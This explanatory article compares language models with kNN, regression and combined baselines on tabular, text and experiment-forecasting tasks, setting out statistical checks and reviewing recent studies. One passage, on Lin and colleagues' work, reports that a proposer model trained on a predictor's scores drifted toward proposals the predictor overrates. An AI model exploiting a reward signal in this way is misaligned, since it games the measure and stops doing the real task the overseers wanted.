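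For numerical answers, mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the miss. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the predictions with the order of the true values. Without ties it is

r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between case i's two ranks and n is the number of cases. If a predictor ranks four experiments correctly except for swapping the middle two, the sum is 2 and r is 0.8. Doubling every prediction would leave r unchanged, so a good rank correlation can go with a large MAE.

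### The ladder of conditions

The simplest baseline always predicts the most common label in the pool, or the average for numerical answers. It shows how much of the score could come from some labels being more common than others. For example, a language model with no examples predicted the direction of effects in Bao and colleagues' education archive correctly 91% of the time, but most of those effects were positive, so always guessing "positive" would also have been right most of the time.

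The next baselines are a plain kNN vote and then a weighted one, in which closer cases count more. If the language model only ties with the plain vote, counting the neighbours' labels is enough to explain its score. If it beats the plain vote but not the weighted one, it may just be giving closer cases more weight.

The next predictor fits logistic regression (for labels) or local regression (for numbers) to the same retrieved examples. With so few examples, the fit needs a penalty on large coefficients, as in the ridge regression that Bao and colleagues ran on nine neighbours. Logistic regression also needs at least two different labels, so when all the neighbours share a label, the predictor should return that label. Including this predictor can change the conclusion. In Bao and colleagues' education data, the language model with retrieved experiments beat the kNN average on rank correlation,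 0.65 to 0.55, but ridge regression scored 0.66.

All these predictors use only the information in the records. Next, the zero-example condition tests the language model for stored knowledge. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) refines this condition by removing the task description, replacing the column names with generic ones, or both. If accuracy drops when a generic name replaces "income", the model was using stored knowledge about incomes.

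Testing the model with random examples separates the benefit of having examples from the benefit of having similar ones. Any eight borrowers show the model the answer format, what the labels mean and roughly how common they are. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, Mistral-7B's weighted F1 was 0.55 with definitions alone, 0.64 with random examples added and 0.77 with retrieved examples instead. About two fifths of the improvement therefore came from adding examples that weren't chosen for their similarity to the query. Mishra and colleagues also tested random examples spread evenly across the labels, which checks whether the model only needed to see every category.

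Finally, the lender runs the model with written reasoning on and off. If the score doesn't change, the written steps add nothing to accuracy, though the network may still do useful computation internally. Ibrahim and Salama found no change in accuracy when they forced models to reason in writing about encrypted files. If written reasoning raises the score, it may do so by helping the model recall facts or count labels, so the lender also runs the zero-example condition with both settings. In Wang and colleagues' research forecasts, raising the reasoning effort from lowest to highest improved rank correlation from 0.61 to 0.65 without any past records in the prompt.

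### Combining the vote with the model's own knowledge

As the gating example showed, a model can beat both kNN and its own zero-example score merely by combining the two answers. The lender can test for this by building a predictor that combines them explicitly. Let r be the neighbours' estimate of the probability of default and q the language model's estimate with no examples. A logistic regression then predicts the combined probability p:

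ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b ln(r / (1 − r)) + c ln(q / (1 − q))

The lender fits a, b and c on the development set, freezes them and scores the result on the test set. The lender can set r to (m + 1)/(k + 2), where m is the number of the k neighbours that defaulted, to avoid infinite values when all or none of them did.

In the earlier example, three of the eight past borrowers defaulted, so r = 4/10, which favours "repaid". If the model with no examples gives a 0.8 chance of default, and a = 0 and b = c = 1, multiplying the odds gives 0.67 × 4 = 2.67, so p is 0.73 and the prediction is "defaulted". Those coefficients would be right if the two classes were equally common and the two sources made independent errors. Fitting the coefficients corrects for overlap between the sources. For numerical answers, an ordinary regression on the two predictions serves the same purpose.

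Two changes would make this baseline stronger. The first is to let b and c vary with label consensus and distance, so that the fitted rule can weight the neighbours by how reliable they are. The second is to take q from the random-examples condition. Without examples, a model's predictions may not reflect the lender's definition of "default", and a combined baseline built on those predictions would be too easy to beat.

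*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) provides a close precedent. It trains a second classifier to combine a language model's zero-example answer with the output of a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. None of the kNN comparisons cited here includes an equivalent baseline, so the gaps they report could include an unmeasured gain from combining two sources.

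### An invented ladder, row by row

The scores below are invented. In this example, a language model scores 84% on 1,000 test applicants when it is given eight retrieved borrowers and written reasoning is turned off.

| Condition | Accuracy (%) | Model's lead (points) | What could still explain the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 62 | 22 | Counting the neighbours' labels |
| Plain kNN | 70 | 14 | Giving closer borrowers more weight |
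| Weighted kNN | 72 | 12 | Fitting a trend to the eight borrowers |
| Logistic regression on the same eight | 75 | 9 | Stored knowledge |
| Model with no examples | 76 | 8 | Learning the task from any examples at all |
| Model with eight random borrowers | 78 | 6 | Merging two separate sources |
| Combined: weighted kNN and model with no examples | 81 | 3 | Merging better versions of the same sources |
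| Combined: logistic regression and model with random borrowers | 82 | 2 | Chance, closer reading of the cases, or reasoning about them |

A lender who compared the model only with plain kNN would report a 14-point gain and might credit it to reasoning. Logistic regression achieves five points of that gain without a language model. The zero-example score matters more, because the model scores six points above plain kNN without any example borrowers. Adding retrieved borrowers raises its score by another eight points, but randomly chosen borrowers would have raised it by two.

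The stronger combined baseline reproduces four of the remaining six points by merging two answers, neither of which involves using stored knowledge to interpret the retrieved cases. That leaves two points, or 20 applicants in 1,000, as possible evidence that the model works something out from the similar cases. If written reasoning raised the model from 84% to 85%, the lender could add that the written steps may help slightly. The model would still be the most accurate predictor in the table, so the lender might well use it, even with so little evidence that it reasons.

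### Find out which queries produce the gap

The overall gap averages over easy and hard queries. The simplest way to separate them is by how many of the neighbours' labels agree. When all eight neighbours repaid, the vote is unanimous, and the model can improve on it only by correctly predicting a label that none of the examples has. Mishra and colleagues also selected the quarter of texts for which the two leading labels were closest in total similarity, a measure that takes distance into account as well as agreement.

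Wang and colleagues measured distance by averaging each table query's distance to its eight neighbours. Because raw distances aren't comparable across tables, they ranked the queries within each dataset and divided the ranks into five bands. They then grouped the queries by both band and label consensus, because the labels of more distant neighbours may also disagree more.

A third breakdown uses the correct answer. Each query falls into one of three groups:

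- The neighbours' vote is right, and the model can only match it or do harm.
- The right label is present but outvoted. The model can gain here by weighting or reading the examples better.
- The right label is absent. Any correct answer must come from outside the neighbours' labels, for example from stored knowledge or a written definition.

A vote among the neighbours can be right only if at least one of them has the right label. In Mishra and colleagues' test sets, this was true for 84% of manifesto sentences, 96% of protest reports and 97% of reports on political violence. The rate was very low for some rare categories. On the development set, it was only 12% for protest reports in the category "demonstration".

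Each group's contribution to the overall gap is its own gap multiplied by its share of the queries, so a 20-point advantage on 5% of applicants adds one point. The lender should report both the group's gap and its contribution. It should also define the groups in advance, because five distance bands crossed with five levels of consensus make 25 cells, and a few will show large differences by chance.

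### Compare the predictors query by query

The model and kNN answer the same queries, so the gap in their accuracy equals the share of queries that only the model gets right minus the share that only kNN gets right. Wang and colleagues call these cases beneficial and harmful overrides, respectively. On Credit G, the one lending dataset among their 19 tables, the model Gemma3-12B and kNN both scored 73.6%. Each was right on 4.8% of the applicants where the other was wrong, so they gave different answers for almost one applicant in ten despite having the same accuracy.

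A paired bootstrap uses this structure to estimate uncertainty. It draws 1,000 queries at random, with repeats allowed, from the 1,000 in the test set, keeps both predictors' answers to each one, and computes the gap. It repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval. Suppose that in the invented ladder only the model is right on 70 applicants and only the stronger combined baseline is right on 50. The gap is two points, with an interval from about −0.1 to 4.1. Because the interval includes zero, the last two points could be luck. Treating the two scores as separate samples would widen the interval to between −1.3 and 5.3.

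When queries are related, the program should draw them in whole groups. Zhao and colleagues drew peptides, keeping each peptide's measurements together, and found no statistically significant difference between the best and second-best predictors on any of their five tasks. Wang and colleagues drew whole datasets from their 19 tables to learn whether the result would hold for tables in general.

Repeated runs on the same test set don't show how much a model's score depends on the examples in that set. One of the models that Zhao and colleagues tested had the same macro-F1 in all five runs. But their smallest test set had only 31 peptides, so one answer changed accuracy by about three percentage points, and a different 31 peptides could have changed the ranking.

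Testing several language models against kNN makes a false positive more likely. If four models are no better than kNN and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Wang and colleagues applied the Holm correction, which limits this risk, to their four models. It uses each model's p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. The correction sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200, three models would pass without the correction, but only the first passes with it, because 0.020 is above 0.05/3 (about 0.017).

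To measure how far two predictors give the same answers, researchers often use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of queries on which the two methods agree, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each method uses each label. If both predict "repaid" for 80% of applicants, pₑ is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Agreement on 84% of applicants then gives a kappa of only 0.5. Narnoli and Surdeanu compared kNN and GPT-4o-mini on AuTexTification, a dataset for detecting machine-generated text. With ten examples, kNN scored 59% and GPT-4o-mini 58%, but kappa was 0.09, so they agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance.

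High agreement is harder to interpret, because two predictors that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of the queries however they work. The queries that kNN gets wrong are more informative. If the language model gives kNN's wrong answer more often with the retrieved examples than without them, the neighbours' labels are probably causing the extra errors.

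## Classification of tables and texts from the same neighbours

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues published a comparison on tables in which a distance-weighted vote scored slightly higher than the best of four openly available language models. For each query, the vote and the models received the same eight neighbours. The models were Google's Gemma3-12B and Gemma3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B (12B means 12 billion weights). When any training record could be chosen as a neighbour, the vote averaged 85.50% across 19 tables and the best model, Gemma3-27B, averaged 85.26%. The other three models trailed the vote by 1.9 to 3.5 points.

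The difference between Gemma3-27B and the vote is too small to show which is better. Its 95% interval runs from 1.12 points in the vote's favour to 0.53 points in the model's. The vote is ahead only because of one table, a set of medical records called Diabetes, on which it scored 74.3% and Gemma3-27B scored 68.3%. Without that table, the model would be 0.08 points ahead.

Some of the vote's lead over the weaker models may come from using accuracy as the measure. Five tables account for about five sixths of Gemma3-12B's deficit. On one of them, the software-defect table PC3, the vote scored 89.9% with only 16 candidate records, while Gemma3-12B scored 72.1%. The vote's score barely changed as the pool grew to 1,250 records, which suggests that it nearly always chose the more common label.

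### How closely the models followed their neighbours

The models in this study depended on the quality of their neighbours about as much as a vote did, though a model that works out answers for itself should depend on it less. Enlarging the candidate pool from 16 records to the full training set supplies closer neighbours without changing the query or lengthening the prompt. It raised the vote's accuracy by 12.7 points and Gemma3-27B's by 12.5.

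Worse neighbours also lowered the language models' scores by about as much as the vote's, or more. When Wang and colleagues turned each row into text and retrieved neighbours with an embedding model, instead of comparing the columns directly, the vote lost 15.9 points, Gemma3-12B lost 15.7 and Qwen3-8B lost 24.2. The prompt still contained the column names and the query's own values, so a model that could get the answer from these should have lost less than the vote, which used only the neighbours.

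The models also seem to treat the mix of labels as evidence. In another test, the researchers replaced the eight nearest rows with eight from the nearest 32, chosen to balance the labels as evenly as possible. Accuracy fell on all 19 tables, by an average of 7.5 points for Gemma3-12B and 10.6 for Qwen3-8B. Some of the replacement rows were farther from the query, which may also have contributed to the drop, but the result is consistent with the models partly counting labels.

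Wang and colleagues tested two models with different prompts, and neither overtook the vote at any pool size. They wrote each row as sentences, then added rules that the model had extracted from the training data, each with up to three conditions. The sentences and rules raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by as much as 3.5 points. They also varied the number of neighbours, k. The vote led in 19 of 21 combinations of pool size and k, and Gemma3-12B was slightly ahead in the other two, which had 16 neighbours and the smallest pools. With 16 candidates and 16 neighbours, retrieval selects every candidate, so the vote runs over the whole pool.

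### Divided neighbours and distant neighbours

The models did better than the vote mainly where the neighbours' labels split evenly. In a table with two labels, a four-four split leaves a plain vote tied, and only the distances can break the tie. At this level of consensus, Gemma3-27B beat the weighted vote by 3.60 points. Two other models also beat it, but Qwen3-8B did worse.

When five, six or seven of the eight neighbours' labels matched, the vote beat all four models on average. Qwen3-8B trailed it by 9.9 points at five out of eight. When the models disagreed with the vote in these groups, they turned right answers into wrong ones more often than they corrected wrong ones. A well-tuned gate for choosing between the vote and the model's own answer would have chosen the vote more often than the models did. When all eight labels matched, the models rarely disagreed with the vote, and there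 was almost no gap.

Distance to the neighbours also mattered, mostly for queries whose neighbours disagreed. In the closest fifth of these queries, Gemma3-27B beat the neighbour vote by 8.1 points. All four models beat the vote in the middle fifth but trailed it in the most distant fifth.

This counts against a simple explanation based on reasoning. If the models had found a rule linking the columns to the label, their lead over an average of the neighbours should have grown as the neighbours became less similar to the query, but it reversed. Useful stored knowledge would also have increased the lead, because it doesn't depend on the neighbours. The results fit better with models that are good at comparing the query with similar rows, perhaps by identifying which columns matter, and lose this advantage when no row is very similar.

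A more complicated account based on reasoning could still fit these results. Eight distant rows with conflicting labels give little evidence for any rule, so a capable reasoner might also fail on them. The vote could also use the exact distances, which the prompt omitted. Some of the groups must also be small, because Diabetes has only 77 test rows in each split and a group includes only those with divided labels at a particular distance.

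### Topics are easier for a vote than sentiment

On texts, the size of the gap varied far more. In January 2026, Narnoli and Surdeanu compared three models with kNN and logistic regression on six datasets, using the same retrieved examples for every predictor. Three of the datasets show how differently the same comparison can turn out (accuracy in %):

| Dataset | Examples | kNN | Logistic regression | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-7B |
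|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 10 | 88 | 88 | 89 | 88 | 88 |
| SST-2 | 10 | 72 | 73 | 92 | 90 | 93 |
| SemEval-2019 | 30 | 47 | 63 | 74 | 66 | 56 |

The task in AG News is to classify news items by topic: world, sports, business, or science and technology. Embeddings place stories about the same subject close together, so the neighbours usually have the right label. For a headline about airlines cutting flights at Chicago's O'Hare airport, nine of the ten retrieved items were about the same cuts. For about half of the test items, all ten neighbours had the same label.

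Equal scores on AG News don't show that the models were voting on the neighbours' labels. GPT-4o-mini and kNN gave the same label for roughly nine items in ten, but any two predictors with these scores would have to agree on at least 77% of items. Narnoli and Surdeanu also ran GPT-4o-mini on 50 items with no examples and again with ten poor ones. Its answers hardly changed (a kappa of 0.86), so it could probably have labelled most of the news items without good neighbours.

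On SST-2 film reviews, where close neighbours can differ in sentiment, the models beat kNN by 18 to 21 points. Most of GPT-4o-mini's lead probably does not come from the examples, since its score stayed at 92% however many it received.

GPT-4o-mini's rate of agreement with the kNN vote also gives little sign that it relied on its neighbours. With ten examples, the two agreed on about 72% of the reviews. There are only two labels, so whenever they disagreed, exactly one was right. Given their overall scores, GPT-4o-mini alone must have been right on about 24% of all reviews and kNN alone on about 4%. GPT-4o-mini was therefore right on 94% of the reviews that kNN classified correctly and on 86% of those it got wrong. A model that ignored its neighbours would show much the same pattern, with slightly lower accuracy on the reviews kNN got wrong because some reviews are hard for any predictor.

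Llama-3.1-8B's score on SST-2 rose from 80% with one example to 90% with 10 and 92% with 20. The model may have learned from the examples how to judge reviews, or the examples may just have made the task and the expected answers clearer.

### How much another simple learner can explain

The dataset listed as SemEval-2019 consists of tweets with four labels: positive, negative, neutral and irrelevant. The competition that Narnoli and Surdeanu cite under that name, however, was about offensive language. With 30 examples, GPT-4o-mini beat kNN by 27 points and Llama-3.1-8B beat it by 19. Logistic regression, trained afresh for each query on the same 30 tweets, beat kNN by 16 points and Qwen-7B by seven.

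However, logistic regression used TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often each word occurs and gives rarer words more weight, while the vote used neighbours chosen by embeddings. Logistic regression's 16-point advantage therefore combines a better way of using the labels with direct access to the words. The same is true of its ten-point advantage with ten examples, so that figure overstates what better aggregation alone could achieve.

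The retrieved tweets give some idea of why the vote did so badly. For one tweet about streaming a video game, the ten neighbours included four variants of the same unrelated joke. A vote counts all four, though together they contain little more information than one.

GPT-4o-mini did learn from the examples on this dataset. Its accuracy rose from 58% with one example to 74% with 30, perhaps partly because "irrelevant" is hard to interpret without seeing how the annotators used it. But logistic regression improved even more over the same range, from 39% to 63%, so a linear classifier can also improve with more examples. GPT-4o-mini's remaining 11-point lead could reflect its better knowledge of language.

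### Relevance and agreement with the vote

Narnoli and Surdeanu attribute the differences between datasets to the relevance of the examples. For 50 queries per dataset, a human annotator marked whether each retrieved text was relevant to the query for the given task. Across the six datasets, average relevance with 20 examples had a correlation of 0.80 with the agreement between GPT-4o-mini and kNN. The researchers interpret this to mean that the models behave like a nearest-neighbour vote when the examples are relevant and otherwise rely on stored knowledge. They conclude that kNN can replace the language model when good examples are available.

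Six datasets provide only weak evidence for a correlation. If relevance and agreement were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would still turn up about 6% of the time. Implicit Prompts, a collection of offensive and inoffensive texts, is also an exception to the pattern. The annotator judged 76% of the ten examples relevant, yet the kappa between GPT-4o-mini and kNN was only 0.39.

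The fallback explanation has some direct support from News Category and AuTexTification, where GPT-4o-mini gave almost the same answers with ten poor examples as with none. On the SemEval tweets, however, even poor examples changed many of its answers (kappa = 0.13). Showing that the neighbours' labels caused particular answers would require a relabelling test, such as the one Mishra and colleagues ran on political texts.

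### When the model has to find the neighbours itself

In both studies, software had already picked out the similar cases. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time, without that help. They gave it the whole training set in one prompt and asked it to label all the test rows. It could write an analysis first but could not run code. The columns had numbers instead of names, which removed most clues about what the values meant.

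The researchers first checked whether Claude had memorised the datasets. They removed every row with a particular label from the training data and asked Claude to label those rows. A predictor that relied only on the prompt could not have produced the missing label, yet Claude recovered it almost perfectly for two well-known datasets, on breast cancer and iris flowers. The researchers excluded these two, two others that Claude had partly memorised, and four on which even the classical methods did no better than guessing the most common label. That left 11 of the original 19 datasets.

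Garnelo and Czarnecki also built 20 tasks with two features each, including spirals, checkerboards and rings, to see how the model predicts when there are few features. Claude received 60 labelled points and had to label a grid of 400 more. The researchers compared its answers with those of 252 versions of classical predictors. A Gaussian process, in which each known point mainly influences the area around it, came closest, agreeing with Claude on 91.6% of the grid. 1-NN agreed on 91.0%. The larger Qwen3-235B also behaved most like distance-based methods.

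Here a strong language model looks like an interpolator, in the broad sense that it predicts from nearby cases. But 91% agreement does not prove that it computes anything like a Gaussian process, because much of each grid lies well inside a region with one label, where most sensible predictors would agree. The disagreements were concentrated near the boundaries.

The resemblance disappeared with more features. Garnelo and Czarnecki randomly mixed the columns of each real dataset to produce versions with one, two, four or more columns, up to the original number. Eight classical predictors held steady or improved as columns were added, while Claude got worse. With 16 or more columns, it usually did no better than always guessing the most common label. The same thing happened when they expanded the two-feature tasks to as many as 64 columns, each a mixture of the original two, even though the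 extra columns added no information and made the underlying problem no harder.

Several simpler explanations didn't account for Claude's errors. Rounding the numbers didn't help, and neither did asking for fewer predictions at a time. Separating the classes completely let the classical methods succeed, but Claude got only about 40% of the way from the accuracy of guessing the most common label to perfect accuracy. Claude could read the table, because when the researchers included the answers as one of up to 60 columns, it found that column and copied it with almost no errors. So it could detect a simple rule in a wide table but struggled to combine many columns that each held part of the answer.

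On the real datasets, none of the 252 classical predictors matched more than 64.8% of Claude's answers on average. Replacing a growing share of their predictions with the most common label, to imitate a predictor that guesses more as columns are added, improved the match by at most 0.64 points. A model that scores below kNN therefore isn't necessarily performing a poor version of kNN.

Claude's explanations didn't settle how it had made its predictions. In a separate run on the two-feature tasks, Claude had to give a written rule and a formula along with its predictions. Both the predictions and the rule fitted the data on six of the 20 tasks. On four more, the predictions fitted but the rule did not, and on the other ten, neither did.

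Wang and colleagues saw no such collapse on wide tables when they supplied eight retrieved rows. Their four models scored between 87% and 92% on Spambase, which has 57 columns, close to the vote's 91%. The studies used different models and datasets, and Wang and colleagues kept the column names. Still, the most likely reason accuracy held up is that the distance calculation had already combined the 57 columns, so the models could do well by reading off the neighbours' labels.

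### What a small or negative gap can mean

These results also do not show that language models cannot reason about examples. With many records, the error bounds for kNN mean that even a perfect reasoner might only match kNN.

Wang and colleagues also gave their models little chance to reason, because they required single-token answers and turned off the Qwen models' thinking mode. The models were small, and those in the table and text comparisons were all old by the end of 2026.

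Limiting a model to a single-token answer can make it fail at simple tasks it could otherwise do. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested how well two models could count the items of a given category in a long list. Written reasoning raised accuracy from 32% to 96% for a Qwen model and from 30% to 62% for a Gemma model. A nearest-neighbour vote also depends on counting, although eight labels are much easier to count than items in a long list.

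The effect of extended reasoning on classification varies. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) tests models on sorting astronomical observations into five classes, and turning on extended reasoning added 7 to 12 points for three of the largest models. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) tested predictions of individual people's survey answers, and extended reasoning changed accuracy by no more than two points. Neither result shows how extended reasoning would have affected classification of Wang and colleagues' tables.

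Language models that write out their reasoning can still do worse than kNN on tables of numbers. In *MachineLearningLM*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave several models randomly chosen rows without column names. With 512 examples, kNN averaged 71.1%, GPT-5-mini 62.5%, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, 58.8%.

With eight examples, however, both models were ahead of kNN. As the number of examples grew, GPT-5-mini went from 2.5 points ahead to 8.6 points behind, mainly because kNN improved by 16 points and GPT-5-mini by less than five. Ding (2026), in *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model*, found a similar plateau in two small GPT-4.1 models on 18 business tables. Five examples reduced their errors, but in a separate test with one to 20 examples, accuracy mostly stayed flat. Whether a language model beats kNN can therefore depend on how many examples the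 researcher provides.

Whether a language model beats kNN can also depend on its training. Dong and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B further on about three million artificial tables, none of which came from the test data. With 512 examples, its accuracy rose from 60.1%, well below kNN, to 75.3%, above it. The network's design therefore had not prevented the model from beating kNN. But the researchers first trained the model to imitate random forests, which combine many decision trees, so the improvement may reflect a better statistical procedure more than a better ability to reason.

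Very small gaps may disappear when someone else runs the experiment. In Ding's study, 126 students ran the same instructions independently, and the error they measured for a given model, table and prompt typically varied by about 15% of its average. The 0.24-point gap between Gemma3-27B and the vote is negligible by comparison. For someone with plenty of examples in the table, a good distance measure and only these models to choose from, the vote would still be the sensible choice, because it is just as accurate and takes almost no compute.

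## Predicting the results of experiments from past records

Some of the largest gaps between language models and kNN appear in predicting the results of experiments. Training even a small language model requires expensive computing, so researchers want to know which ideas are worth testing. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (October 2026), Wang and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to predict how much a proposed change would improve an AI system. They had 2,653 records of real experiments, which together took about 172,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

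The records cover nine environments. Each has a fixed starting point, such as a small model with a standard training recipe, and a fixed way of scoring changes to it. Six involve training language models from scratch, two involve training existing models further on mathematics or code, and one involves speeding up the software that runs a finished model. Each record describes one change and its gain, which is the difference between the score with the change and the score of that environment's starting point.

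### Records from the same environment

For each of five environments, Wang and colleagues gave the model past records from that environment and asked it to predict the gains from changes not in the records. They gave the same records to kNN and to ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. The table shows Spearman's rank correlation between the predicted and measured gains.

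| Environment | Records | kNN | Ridge | Model, no records | Model with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small OLMo3 model | 320 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Diffusion language model | 536 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics training | 180 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Code training | 34 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Running speed | 457 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

The model averaged 0.506 without records, slightly below kNN's 0.558, and 0.774 with them. Its 0.22 advantage over kNN therefore depends on the records, but they don't explain it alone, because kNN used them too. The gap also doesn't seem to be due to kNN using at most ten records per prediction, since ridge regression was trained on all of them and averaged only 0.598.

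kNN did worst on code training, where it had only 34 records to choose from. Even the model with no records did better there.

For running speed, which method does better depends on the measure. The predictions of the model with records were off from the true gain by an average of 1.3 tokens per second, against 13.2 for kNN. A setting that degrades the text too much counts as having zero speed, so a predictor that misses the failure makes a very large error. The model probably learned from the records which settings fail. But Wang and colleagues also had each method pick three of 16 candidates to try. kNN's best pick fell short of the best candidate by an average of 1.6 tokens per second, while the model's best pick fell short by 2.5. In the other four environments, the model's picks were better than kNN's.

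### Records from other environments

Wang and colleagues then tested whether records help in an environment that has none of its own. For each of five environments that train ordinary language models, they supplied 244 records from the other four and asked for predictions of the gains from 71 changes. The mean rank correlation was 0.36 for kNN, 0.63 for the model without the records, and 0.73 for the model with them.

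Subtracting the scores step by step splits each gap into the model's lead before it reads any records and its improvement from reading them.

| Source of the records | kNN's score | Model's lead with no records | Added by records | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same environment | 0.56 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Other environments | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Other environments, leaving out Nanochat | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

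Across environments, nearly three quarters of the gap is present before Claude reads any records. That part reflects what Claude already knew about training methods and whatever it could infer from the descriptions of the environment and the proposed change. The improvement from reading records is smaller, and its 95% interval excludes zero in only three of the five environments.

Nanochat, the small model from the Muon example, accounts for much of the difference. kNN's rank correlation on Nanochat was −0.17, slightly worse than random ordering. Without Nanochat, the share of the gap that exists before any records are provided falls to about three fifths.

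The model's early lead also matters less for choosing experiments. On the four environments other than Nanochat, kNN's best pick fell short of the best candidate by 0.0019 bits per byte on average. The model with no records did equally well, and adding records halved its shortfall. A researcher who wanted only the best few ideas would therefore have gained little here from the model's prior knowledge, but a good deal from letting it read the records.

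### Why similar records misled kNN

In the Muon example, kNN predicted that a variant of an optimiser Nanochat already used would improve performance. The variant instead made performance worse by about six times the standard deviation of repeated runs of the unchanged recipe, so random variation is unlikely to explain the result.

The recorded gains are measured from different starting points. Switching to Muon can help a recipe that uses an older optimiser, while a recipe that already has Muon gains only the difference between two versions of Muon. The nearest-neighbour method averages these gains together as if they were the same kind. A simple extra feature, such as whether the recipe already contains the proposed method, could have let kNN distinguish these cases without any reasoning.

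Language models can make a similar mistake even with past records in the prompt. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to predict the gains of proposed changes. Given 100 past records, the model predicted that a change to Nanochat's optimiser would help, but the change did harm.

Lin and colleagues used these predictions as rewards to train a second model to propose changes. As training went on, the proposals became less like the original records. GPT-6 Sol ranked 72% of pairs of proposals correctly at first but only 37% by the end, which is worse than guessing. The drop is partly because the training rewards proposals that the predictor overrates.

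A fairer test kept the proposals fixed and varied the records. GPT-6 Sol ranked 46% of pairs correctly with the original records, and 61% after the researchers ran some of the most promising proposals and added the results. The added records were closer to the new proposals, but they also doubled the number of records, so the improvement could have come from closeness, quantity or both. Either way, the model couldn't make up for the missing records by reasoning from the original ones.

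### How strong the baselines were

In their comparison, Wang and colleagues used TF-IDF word weights to represent each change for kNN and ridge regression. These weights can fail to capture the similarity between two descriptions of the same idea in different words. They also tend to treat two nearby learning rates as unrelated terms, whereas the language model can treat them as numbers. Some of the gap between the language model and these baselines may therefore come from better similarity and better use of features, two of the five possible parts of such a gap.

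The researchers tuned k for the smallest average error but compared the methods mainly by rank correlation. kNN predicted the median of its neighbours' gains, which ignores extreme values and can give several candidates the same prediction. Both choices make sense for keeping errors small but may have lowered kNN's rank correlation.

The published scores also allow a rough estimate of what a baseline that merged kNN with the model's own forecast might achieve. Let a and b be the correlations of two forecasts with the true outcome. If the two forecasts are related only through that outcome, the best weighted sum of them has a correlation of

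√( (a² + b² − 2a²b²) / (1 − a²b²) )

For mathematics training, kNN scored 0.61 and the language model without records scored 0.43. Combining the two would give 0.67, close to the 0.70 the language model scored with records, so combining could explain nearly all of its advantage. For the diffusion model, combining gives only 0.61, well below the 0.78 the language model scored with records.

Within the five environments, merging would score about 0.67 on average, roughly halfway from kNN's score to the model's. Across environments, the same calculation gives about 0.68, and merging accounts for about half of what the records add. The formula is for ordinary correlations, not rank correlations, and two real forecasts may share errors, which would usually make merging less useful. Still, the calculation suggests that reading the records could add only about 0.10 within environments and 0.05 across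 them, beyond the gain from merging.

### Better ways to combine the same records

A stronger numerical predictor can sometimes close the gap completely. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), predictors forecast the rest of a training run from its first 20%. The skill score is 0 for repeating the last observed value and 1 for a perfect forecast.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.67 without any related runs in its prompt and 0.80 with three. A simple method that transferred the shape of the same three runs to the new one scored 0.60. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to add a lot over that baseline, but it scored slightly below FT-PFN, a neural network built to predict learning curves, which reached 0.82 with the same three runs and a numerical description of their settings. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on runs that trained a model from scratch, and FT-PFN did better on runs that trained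 an existing model further.

*ExAtlas*, the study of social science experiments by Bao and colleagues, provides an even simpler example. Its main method represents each experiment as a vector and looks for a weighted average of past experiments' vectors that is close to the new experiment's vector. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The method then predicts the new result by applying the same weights to the past results.

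Suppose past studies tested breaks of 5, 10 and 20 minutes and found effects of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40. To predict the effect of an 18-minute break, the method can put a weight of 0.2 on the 10-minute study and 0.8 on the 20-minute study, which gives an average length of exactly 18 minutes. The predicted effect is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.36, whereas a plain average of the three effects is 0.23. No weighted average of the three lengths reaches 40 minutes, so the method would give no prediction for a 40-minute break.

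This is interpolation in the narrow sense, but it ranked effects better than anything else Bao and colleagues tried on the same targets. The language model was GPT-5.4.

| Predictor | Management and psychology (59 effects) | Education (531 effects) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, no past results | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Language model with past results | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| kNN average | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Ridge regression on the neighbours | 0.69 | 0.66 |
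| Weighted combination | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The language model received the past experiments with the largest weights in the weighted combination, along with their results. In management and psychology, it still ranked effects slightly less accurately than kNN. Its average error there was smaller than kNN's (0.95 against 1.09), but its average squared error was larger, which suggests that a few of its predictions were far off. In education, it beat kNN on all three measures, but the weighted combination did better than both.

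These results cover only the experiments for which a weighted average was likely to work. Bao and colleagues kept only the experiments that a mixture of past experiments could closely reproduce, which were 20% of those in management and psychology and 34% of those in education. A language model might have a larger advantage on the rest. But where close precedents exist, a model's advantage over a plain average may only mean that the average used poor weights.

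### Comparisons in which only one side has the records

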